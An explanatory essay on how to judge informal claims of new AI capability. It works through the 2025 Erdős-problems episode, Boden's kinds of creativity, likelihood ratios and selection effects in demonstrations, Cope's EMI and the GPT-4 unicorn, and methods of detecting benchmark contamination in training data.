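# How to Tell New AI Capability from Recombined Templates in Informal Claims

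## What does it mean to say that an AI has done something new?

An informal capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, supported by an example, a post or a demonstration rather than a designed test. People have made such claims for about as long as there have been computers, and others have answered that the machine only rearranged what people had put into it. Today the argument is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous collections of text. The two sides often agree on every fact about an output but disagree about which of several meanings of "new" applies and how much a new output reveals about the system that produced it.

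### The ten Erdős problems

An episode from October 2025 illustrates most of the confusions. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many conjectures scattered across more than a thousand papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each one "open" or "solved". Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University saw Problem 339 listed there as open and thought it too approachable to have stayed that way so long. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he put the problem to ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution.

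Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced this accurately on October 12. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Bubeck praised GPT-5 Pro for its literature search and put "solved" in quotation marks, since someone else had solved the problem twenty years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then searched for more such cases, and Sellke reported ten problems that were "listed as open". When Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed on the news, he changed this to "unsolved", saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The word "found" was also ambiguous, as The Decoder pointed out at the time, because one can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up.

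Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no paper that solves the problem. A disclaimer under each open problem on Erdős Problems contains the same warning, along with a request to search the literature before spending much effort. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, recounts that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized.

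A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) described what the model had done. Sawhney and Sellke gave it a link to or a screenshot of every problem labelled "open" and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. It returned published solutions to ten, some of which were hard to find. Problem 339 comes from a hundred-page paper with roughly 700 later citations, any of which might have held the answer. The solution to Problem 1043 is in a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind that remark is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The answer to Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary, so the obvious search terms would have missed it.

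Within days, Olson (2025) exaggerated in the opposite direction, writing in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the researchers had asked for references and received them. Bloom was more balanced than either extreme, judging the literature search impressive enough without anyone describing it as something else.

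More problems labeled "open" turned out to have been solved already. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a student, Kevin Barreto, announced an AI solution to Problem 333 at Christmas 2025, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later sweep of 700 problems with the same label. The team counted 13 as addressed, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature.

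### How a language model comes by an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the parameters hold a great deal of information about grammar, facts and ways of arguing, although nobody can look it up there as they would in a book.

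Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the model's own answers. They also give it problems whose answers can be checked, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. To answer a question, the finished model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Many systems also search the web while answering.

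A model's correct proof may come from a web page the model has just read, a passage in its training data, or steps it worked out, and may well combine all three. A reader cannot tell which from the proof alone.

*Memorization* is storing particular training items closely enough that the model can reproduce them. *Generalization* is success on cases that differ from those in the training data, and the term means little unless one says how far they differ. A model can do both, though classical learning theory more or less treated them as opposites and held that a model flexible enough to memorize anything should predict poorly. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains why researchers abandoned that view. About ten years ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could memorize completely random labels, yet the same networks did well on new pictures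 when trained on correct labels. Memorizing can even help a model generalize, because a model that stores the penguin as an exception can keep its general rule about birds unchanged. So showing that a model has memorized a text does not show that it can do nothing else.

A *template* is a stored pattern with open slots. Christopher Strachey wrote an early program that composed love letters from one. cs4fn gives a typical pattern, "You are my [adjective] [noun]", which the program filled at random from word lists to produce, say, "You are my tender affection". A template can also be larger, such as a standard method of proof, which has slots for the objects to which a mathematician applies it. *Recombination* means making an output by joining or filling known parts. Strachey's program did nothing else, but an engineer who builds a bridge from standard components also recombines, so knowing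 that an output was recombined isn't enough to judge how much ability it took.

A *capability* is reliable success on a described kind of task, including cases the system has not seen before. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) proposes a similar usage for software testing. There, a capability is a specification of expected behavior that a model meets to some degree, which testers measure by a failure rate. Under either definition, a single success or mistake is not enough to show whether a system has a capability.

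### What can be new

Sometimes the only new thing about an output is its wording, which is the easiest kind of novelty to produce. Strachey's program had about 70 words and could produce some three hundred billion letters, according to Columbia University Libraries, so nearly every letter it printed was new.

New content is a fact, an answer or a theorem that nobody had stated before in any words. None of the ten October results meets this definition. A January 2026 solution to Problem 728 does, though its new content is modest. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that nobody had found the result in the literature, but that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

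A combination can be new even if none of its parts are. The October search contains a small example that both sides of the quarrel overlooked. Problem 750 concerns graphs, networks of points and links, and asks in effect for a large set of points with no links among them. An older paper had proved a related result, that in a suitable graph, one can choose from any m points at least (1 − ε)m that divide into two sides, with no links inside either side. GPT-5 found this paper and deduced that the larger side is a set of the kind the problem asks for. That side contains at least half of the chosen points, just under m/2, which is as many as the problem requires. Bubeck and colleagues call the deduction easy and, as far as they know, the model's own. The older paper did not include this step, which makes its theorem a partial answer to Erdős's question.

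A method can also be new, in the sense that nobody had tried it on the problem before. For example, according to Nature, an AI solution to Problem 1196 in 2026 avoided the translation into probability theory that human attempts had started with. A new method can lead to an old result, as when a mathematician finds a second proof of a known theorem.

This leaves open for whom the thing is new. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates psychological creativity, where a surprising and valuable idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Her example is a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is no less imaginative. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been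 steering the conversation that way and had mentioned one of the key ideas.

Both halves of the example apply to language models, but it is harder to find out what a model has seen in training than whether a girl has read *Macbeth*. The training data may include most of the public web, and the model's own account of what it has seen is unreliable. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years before. GPT-5 had not cited Alon. The proof was new to the two researchers but not to the world. Whether it was new to the model is a question about contamination, the presence of test questions or their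 answers in the training data.

Whether an AI has done something new also depends on the hints it was given. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, a result he had recently worked out and to which the model had no access. It wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then started afresh with the simpler equation for flat space, which the model solved. When he returned to the black hole equation, the model found the right symmetries, but it was Lupsasca who had chosen the warm-up problem.

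Boden also distinguishes three ways a new idea can come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as poetic images and scientific analogies do. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry, and finds things that its rules always allowed but nobody had noticed. Transformational creativity changes the rules. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of August Kekulé, who had to drop chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring. Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change makes something newly possible.

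People who dismiss an output as "mere recombination" are usually judging it by the standard of transformation, which is very high. Boden observes that the vast majority of original work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that Shakespeare's images are combinations. She also writes that a computer can pair stored concepts forever, and that the hard part is producing pairs worth having. Even JAPE, a 1990s program that made punning riddles from fixed schemas ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer"), needed a network of over 30,000 entries covering the sound, spelling and meaning of words, along with rules for which words would fit each slot.

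### New output and general ability

Claims like Weil's conflate whether the output is new with whether the system has a general ability. Either can be true without the other.

Strachey's program gives new outputs without general ability. It could print unique letters all day, and it could not have replied to one.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, found new combinations of moves and played equally well from positions that were new to it. One combination was so unlike a machine's play that Kasparov accused its makers of cheating. Its ability was general within chess but did not extend to other tasks, so a claim about a capability needs to specify the kind of task.

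An AI can show a real ability by producing a result that is already known. A pocket calculator's answer to 7 times 8 is not new, but the calculator can also multiply any other numbers that fit on its display. Bubeck's own experiment with GPT-5 Pro is a less clear case. Gradient descent searches for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper examined which step sizes ensure that the gains never grow from one step to the next. Its first version proved that this holds for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. A second version proved that it holds for all steps up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave the model only the first version and asked it to improve the result. In about 17 minutes, it proved the result for steps up to 1.5/L. He checked that the proof was correct, that the model had not searched the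 web, and that the argument differed from the one in the second version. The result added nothing to mathematics, because a stronger theorem was already public. It is still better evidence of an ability to prove theorems than the ten October solutions were, though it is only one success.

The fourth pairing, an old output and no general ability, occurs with famous brainteasers. A model gives the well-known answer to the original puzzle, and often gives it again after someone rewrites the puzzle so that the solution is obvious. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* treats this as a clear case of overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training examples, but adds that the problem may be limited to puzzles that sound alike.

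Weil's October 2025 post was wrong about newness, but critics who inferred that GPT-5 had done nothing of interest were also wrong. It had shown some ability to find existing results in the mathematical literature, which is hard for mathematicians.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute is older than any working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Its role was to help make available what they already knew, which describes GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems fairly well.

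Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He agreed that she had no evidence of originality in the machines of her day, but denied that this showed anything about what machines could do. In response to the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything "really new", he asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. If drawing on earlier material rules out originality, it rules it out for people too.

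Turing then considered what he thought was a better form of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He added that a mind that grasps a fact does not grasp all its consequences at once, so merely working them out can be valuable. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* finds this change of subject peculiar, since Lovelace had written about originating, not surprising. The complaint is fair because surprise depends on what the observer expected. An observer may be surprised because the machine did something remarkable or because he did not know about earlier work.

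## How much does one surprising output prove?

A surprising output is evidence of an ability only if a system with that ability is more likely to produce it than one that lacks the ability. Improbability alone is not evidence, because the exact wording of any long answer is extremely improbable whatever kind of system wrote it.

What people expect from a language model depends mostly on their guess about its training data. Nobody has read more than a small fraction of the public web, and people are poor judges of what is missing from it. Someone who assumes that nobody ever wrote a pirate shanty about photosynthesis may therefore be wrong to conclude that the model cannot have copied one. Developers cannot fully anticipate their own models either. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that a model's overall error in predicting text follows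 regular trends, while its specific capabilities and outputs are hard to foresee. People should therefore expect some surprises from any new model.

### One success, fifty users, ten trials

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, describes it as the factor by which one could revise the odds between two hypotheses. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

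Suppose a new model has either a general ability at some task or a narrow one that works mainly on cases close to its training data. A general ability would succeed on 50% of prompts, and a narrow one on 10%. Before seeing any output, an observer thinks the narrow ability is four times as likely, so the odds of a general ability are 1 to 4, or a 20% probability.

If the observer chooses a prompt in advance and the model succeeds on the only try, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. One success obtained this way is respectable evidence because it raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%.

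Often, fifty people try something and one of them posts a success, so everyone else learns only that at least one of the fifty succeeded. If the model has a general ability, this is practically certain. If it has a narrow one that succeeds 10% of the time, the probability that all fifty attempts fail is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, about 0.5%, so the probability of at least one success is 99.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.005, and an observer who gave general ability a 20% chance beforehand should stay at about 20%, even if the screenshot is identical to one from a single trial. This is a selection effect, which arises because people report successes and not failures.

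If the observer fixes ten prompts in advance and the model succeeds on seven, the ratio is (0.5⁷ × 0.5³) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9³), or about 13,400, which leaves hardly any doubt between the two hypotheses. If the model succeeds on only one, the ratio is about 1/40, which is strong evidence against a general ability. Someone who posts that one success and leaves out the nine failures makes the result look like evidence for the ability.

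| What the observer learns | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a general ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success on a prompt fixed in advance | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| At least one success among 50 users | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 20% |
| Seven successes on ten prompts fixed in advance | 11.7% | 0.0009% | 13,400 | 99.97% |
| One success on ten prompts, with every result reported | 1% | 38.7% | 1/40 | 0.6% |

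The starting odds are a matter of judgment, and differences in them explain much of the disagreement over demonstrations. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 100 reaches only about 5% after the single success that took the first observer past 50%, and neither has made a mistake. After seven successes in ten, both are above 99%.

The figure of 13,400 holds only if the ten trials are independent. If the prompts are rewordings of one question, so that the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong, ten successes are no stronger evidence than one. The figure also depends on the observer keeping to the plan. Rubin (2025) doubts that registering a plan in advance makes a test easier to judge if the researchers may then depart from it, because each departure raises the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount.

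A success is also weaker evidence when we don't know what is in the training data. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the data contains the answer to the prompt, and that either kind of system will produce the answer if it does. A system with the general ability then succeeds 65% of the time, and one with the narrow ability succeeds 37% of the time. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.8, and one success raises the probability of a general ability to about 31%.

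### When more successes do not help

Both hypotheses predict the same result on some prompts. A model with a general ability to solve logic puzzles will solve the famous ones, and so will a model that has stored the famous solutions. If both succeed on 90% of these, each success has a ratio of 1, and even a thousand successes leave the observer at 20%, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A single prompt for which the two hypotheses predict different results would be more informative.

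Physics has faced the same difficulty. Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse measurements tested Einstein's law of gravity, but a range of theories besides Einstein's predict that law. The philosopher Alan Chalmers used the example to argue that high-level theories can never face a severe test. Mayo (2021) agrees that the eclipse results did not severely test all of general relativity, but denies that this shows no theory can pass such a test. For a claim about an AI system, the remedy is to look for tasks on which stored answers and a general ability would give different results.

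### Would the test have caught a false claim?

Under Mayo's own standard, severity, data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were false. The minimal version is that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have exposed its flaws (Mayo, 2024).

In the example, the single prompt fixed in advance had a 90% chance of exposing a narrow system, while the fifty users had about a 0.5% chance. A narrow system would succeed on seven or more prompts out of ten in about one of every 110,000 such tests. Most demonstrations are weak tests because they have little chance of exposing a narrow system. For example, a company that shows a prepared video would have shown a different one if the first attempt had gone badly.

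So far, severity and the likelihood ratio agree, because the calculation for the fifty users included how the success came to light in the evidence. Mayo disagrees with statisticians who think the ratio contains everything relevant once the data are in. She worries about hypotheses that people invent after seeing the result. She cites the statistician George Barnard, who observed that there is always a rival hypothesis that things just had to turn out the way they did, which fits the data perfectly. Viewers of demonstrations do something similar when they see a clever answer and only then name the ability it is supposed to reveal, such as a grasp of irony.

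A hypothesis tailored to a surprising output should start with very low odds. If both hypotheses are fixed beforehand, the likelihood ratio is also hard to inflate by repeated prompting. Someone who keeps prompting a narrow system until the ratio reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever getting there. Both points support using the ratio, but they are little help to a reader who doesn't know what other results the person would have announced.

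Mayo also objects that there may be hypotheses other than the two being compared. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite ratio, but it hardly supports the figure of 90%. Seven successes in ten likewise give little support to the specific figure of 50%. They nearly rule out a system that succeeds 10% of the time, but they favour the 50% hypothesis by a ratio of only about 2.8 over a system with a large stock of templates that succeeds 40% of the time. They also favour a rate of 70% over 50%, by about 2.3.

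### EMI and the forged Chopin

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) in 1981, when he was stuck on an opera commission, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*. Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* recounts that an early version followed the textbook rules for Bach chorales and produced work like a C student's. Cope then spent months entering 300 real chorales into a database and wrote a program that cut them up and recombined the pieces.

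Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, traces musical recombination to eighteenth-century dice games. One by Mozart has 176 measures, which players can assemble into some 46 quadrillion pieces by throwing two dice. Mozart wrote those measures to fit together, but when Cope shuffled two of Mozart's sonatas beat by beat, he got gibberish.

EMI begins by looking for "signatures", patterns that recur across a composer's works. It compares the distances between notes because similar patterns can use different notes. For example, C–B–C–E–C♯–D moves −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 in half steps, and D–C♯–D–F–D♯–E moves −1, +1, +3, −2, +1. These match if the program tolerates differences of one half step. EMI keeps the signatures intact and in place, and sorts the other fragments by their harmonic function. It then uses the order of functions in an existing work "as a template" and fills each slot with a fragment that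 has the same function. Finally, it shifts notes up or down to smooth the joins.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalls being "truly shaken" in 1995 when he played an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin, whose own mazurkas he knew very well. In a longer account, *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he adds that he might not have accepted the piece as a lost Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. When he later played EMI's music to lecture audiences, about a third of listeners usually failed to pick out the genuine Bach, and at the Eastman School of Music nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for the real one. *Silicon Bach*, a posting that reproduces a 1997 New York Times report by George Johnson, describes an audience in Oregon that heard a piece by Bach,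 one by EMI and one by Steven Larson, a professor of music theory. The audience took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's.

These trials are decent evidence that EMI could write short pieces that trained musicians mistake for a great composer's work, since the musicians would probably have noticed a clumsy imitation, but they are not evidence that EMI did anything beyond recombination. Hofstadter knew how the program worked, so no mazurka could have made it more likely that it worked some other way. Instead, he revised his view of the task. He had thought it nearly impossible for a simple mechanism to produce music that moved him, and he now feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was "a lot shallower" than he had believed. People who infer a general ability from a striking output usually overlook the possibility that the task needed less ability than they thought.

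Selection played a part here too. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) counts more than 6,000 works and says he usually rejected output that imitated its sources too closely. Those rejected pieces are the ones in which listeners could most easily have heard the copying.

Some of EMI's critics were no more willing to risk being wrong. Stephen Smoliar credited a successful concert to the human performers. Cope had recorded an album on a computer-controlled piano, partly to meet this kind of criticism, but another reviewer complained that the playing lacked human expression. Jim Aikin heard "bad Mozart" in the output, which is a fair criticism of a piece of music, but he also claimed that no program could ever write good Mozart. A local newspaper critic panned a performance two weeks before it took place. Pacific Standard reported a similar story about Cope's successor to EMI, a program named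 Emily Howell. A chemistry professor heard its music without knowing the source and called the concert one of the most moving of his life. Six months later, at a lecture on the program, he heard a recording of the same concert and, as Cope remembers it, said he could tell at once that a computer had composed the music.

Cope claimed less for EMI than the debate over it might suggest. He considered himself the composer and compared the computer to a well-organized shovel. Jordanous (2011), in *Computer Models of Musical Creativity?*, quotes his admission that the program "was never meant to model musical creativity".

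### The GPT-4 unicorn

Anyone could find out how EMI worked, but OpenAI disclosed very little about GPT-4, the model that produced the best-known single output of the early chatbot years. In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long study of an early version of GPT-4. Bubeck later moved to OpenAI and took part in the Erdős affair.

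In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck describes testing GPT-4 with mathematical puzzles and the analysis of poems. Each time, his team was left wondering whether the answer was somewhere on the internet. He then asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code that people mostly use for diagrams in scientific papers. The drawing was imperfect and rather abstract, but it had a horn, a tail and the other expected parts. Bubeck concluded that the model "really understands what is a unicorn".

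Bubeck's method was better than that of most people who post screenshots, because he looked for a prompt on which a system that retrieved stored answers would fail. His argument depends on how sure we can be that such a system would have failed. He was confident that there was no TikZ unicorn online, asked who would draw one in a mathematical language, and says that further experiments confirmed it. But TikZ users do draw animals for fun. *The TikZlings package* (samcarter, 2025) documents a collection of them, which grew out of an earlier package of marmots. A manual from 2025 can't establish what GPT-4 had seen by 2023, but it makes Bubeck's rhetorical question less persuasive.

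Even if no such drawing existed for the model to copy, its output would not prove that it understands unicorns. The model could have learned from ordinary prose that a unicorn is a horse with a horn, learned from other people's diagrams how to place ellipses and triangles, and combined the two. This recombination would still take a good deal of ability, but the drawing alone cannot show how far that ability extends to other objects or drawing languages.

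Viewers tend to generalize from one output as they would with a person. A person who can write code that draws a recognizable unicorn can almost certainly do the same for a giraffe. *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that inferring general competence from one performance is reasonable with humans but not with machines.

Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, said that the study "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", according to the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). The scientist and critic Gary Marcus objected more broadly that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-4 had generalized to new cases. He also relayed a point from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users'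 experiments to the training data, which would spoil those prompts for later tests. Nobody outside the company could therefore reliably estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, although this does not show that the unicorn was a copy.

Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers. When asked which single digit to change in a sum to alter the result in a given way, it guessed, then made more mistakes defending the guess. He said that proving theorems that humans could not prove would be a demonstration with "just no ambiguity". AI systems have since produced new theorems, such as the solution to Erdős Problem 728, but people still disagree about what to conclude from them.

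Drawing the unicorn has become a stock exercise. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* prints the prompt with code for running it. In *Unicorn-Test*, the programmer brsolo collects drawings by various downloadable models and remarks that this is not a good test, though perhaps better than some because it is too silly for anyone to game. A good unicorn is weaker evidence now than it was in 2023, because the prompt and many answers to it are public.

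### Failures are weak evidence too

Sceptics often answer a striking success with a screenshot of a blunder, and the same arithmetic applies to failures. In the running example, a general ability fails on half of all prompts and a narrow one on 90%. One failure on a prompt fixed in advance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56, which lowers the probability of a general ability from 20% to about 12%. A report that at least one of fifty users got a failure leaves that probability practically unchanged, because such a failure is almost certain on either hypothesis. Failures are also shared selectively. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of OpenAI's 2020 model, complained that people like to share good samples but critics like to share bad ones even more.

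A failure may also be the questioner's fault. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who experimented extensively with GPT-3, argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model can fail at something it can do because the prompt is poorly written, there are too few examples, or the settings are unsuitable. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. If this leads to a wrong answer, the model will repeat that answer every time, even though it might answer correctly on most tries at a higher temperature. Ten identical failures at temperature zero are therefore no more evidence of inability than one.

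The worked example partly supports Gwern's rule. Suppose a prompt has an even chance of being so bad that any system would fail on it. A general ability now succeeds 25% of the time and a narrow one 5%, so a success still has a ratio of 5. A failure has a ratio of 0.79, which lowers the probability of a general ability only slightly, from 20% to about 16%. Bad prompts therefore weaken the evidence from failures but not from successes. Answers in the training data have the opposite effect, so Gwern's rule needs a qualification, because a success may prove only the presence of a stored answer.

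Cognitive scientists have long dealt with this problem in infants and animals. They distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which shows knowledge that their poor hand control had hidden. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models in asking how to compare them fairly with people.

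Defenders can turn the distinction into an excuse by invoking it after every failure. To find out whether an obstacle explains a failure, one has to remove the obstacle and test again. Firestone's other example is the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he did not need to speak, this failure makes it much more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

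Ernest Davis ran a small test of this kind on GPT-3. The model had a reputation for answering nonsense questions as if they made sense, and its defenders replied that a better prompt, which invited it to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense, would fix this. Davis used such a prompt, added the option "I don't know" and three worked examples, and reported every question he asked with it. The defenders were right that the original failures depended partly on the prompt, but the new prompt led to other failures. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

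## How can one find out whether the model had already seen the answer?

When a claim comes from a one-off post, hardly anyone can say how likely it is that the training data contained the answer. Researchers have made more progress with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, because they know exactly which questions and answers to look for.

### How an answer reaches a model

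The simplest check is to search the training data for an exact copy, which is possible only when the data is available. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few language models whose developers publish the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

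A model may also see only part of an item. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of detection methods, mentions the document the question was based on and later discussions of the benchmark as two common sources. Either may contain the one detail that a solver needs.

A semantic duplicate has the same content as a test item in different words. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [[1, 2], [3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps track of the lists it hasn't finished processing. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have little text in common, but a model that has learned the one in the training data can solve the exercise.

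Developers can also train a model on the type of task without including any of the test questions, much as students practice on past papers. This is a legitimate way to learn, but a good score then does not show how the model would do on a kind of problem it was not trained on.

A model can find the answer by searching the web during the test, as happened with the ten Erdős problems, so the answer need not have been in its training data. Testers can turn search off or read the log of pages the model opened, but someone looking at a screenshot can do neither. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested eight models without web access. They included downloadable models hosted by outside firms in case the AI companies' own services were searching the web without disclosing it.

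No single check covers all these routes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Searching the training data

The oldest check looks for shared strings of text. OpenAI screened GPT-3's test questions for runs of 13 consecutive words (13-grams) that also occurred in the training data. For GPT-4, it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. These searches take little computation, but they miss paraphrases and translations. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found that a large code collection still contained remnants of the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval after its makers had removed matching strings.

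Researchers can search for semantic duplicates with an embedding model, which converts each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for each benchmark item and for about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, made up of a 1% sample of the text from the first stage of training and everything from the later stages. For each item, they picked out the closest 0.1% of training passages. Since a passage can be on the same topic without being a duplicate, they then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check up to 100 of these candidates from each data set for whether the passage posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key insight.

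By this standard, every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The MBPP figure is less of a concern because exercises like flattening a list are so common that any large collection of Python code will contain them. The CodeForces figure is more surprising, though easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

The team calls both figures lower bounds, because it searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms could also make the figures too high. With 100 candidates per item, even a 1% false-alarm rate would give 63% of items at least one false duplicate. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labeled by hand, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The figures therefore depend heavily on a second, stronger model, which rechecked the flagged pairs.

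The researchers then ran seven published filters, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had used for their own models, on the duplicates they had found. Two of the filters compare program code, so the researchers did not run them on CodeForces, whose items are mostly text. The best of the other five removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and the five together removed 10.9%. All seven together removed 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data and the search could find only the duplicates that were left. Even so, a developer can honestly report having removed test questions from the training data while leaving thousands of equivalent questions in place.

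Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that the questions are online, not that any particular developer trained on them. The paper also estimates that contamination raised scores by three to five points, but it calculates that figure by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, without observing any model with and without the exposure.

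### Questioning the model

If the training data is secret, researchers can look for traces of it in the model's behavior. In a test devised by Deng and colleagues, the researcher hides one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is right, and asks for the missing text. Knowing the subject should not help much, since a wrong answer could be almost anything. A model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the question.

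This test is weaker evidence of memorization when the hidden text is easy to guess. If a question asks which planet is closest to the sun and offers Mercury, Venus, Mars and a blank, anyone could reasonably guess "Earth" for the blank. Reddy M and Karmakar ran this test on six models, along with a variant that hides one long word of the question itself. The models reproduced 14% of the wrong options exactly and 47% of the missing words. The researchers flagged 72.5% of questions as memorized because they compared these results with random guessing, which would almost never succeed. They did not measure how often a well-read guesser who had never seen the exam would succeed, which is the proper comparison. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced a hidden word and scored 29% on the ordinary four-option questions, barely above chance. Such low scores from a strong model suggest a fault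 in how the test collected its answers.

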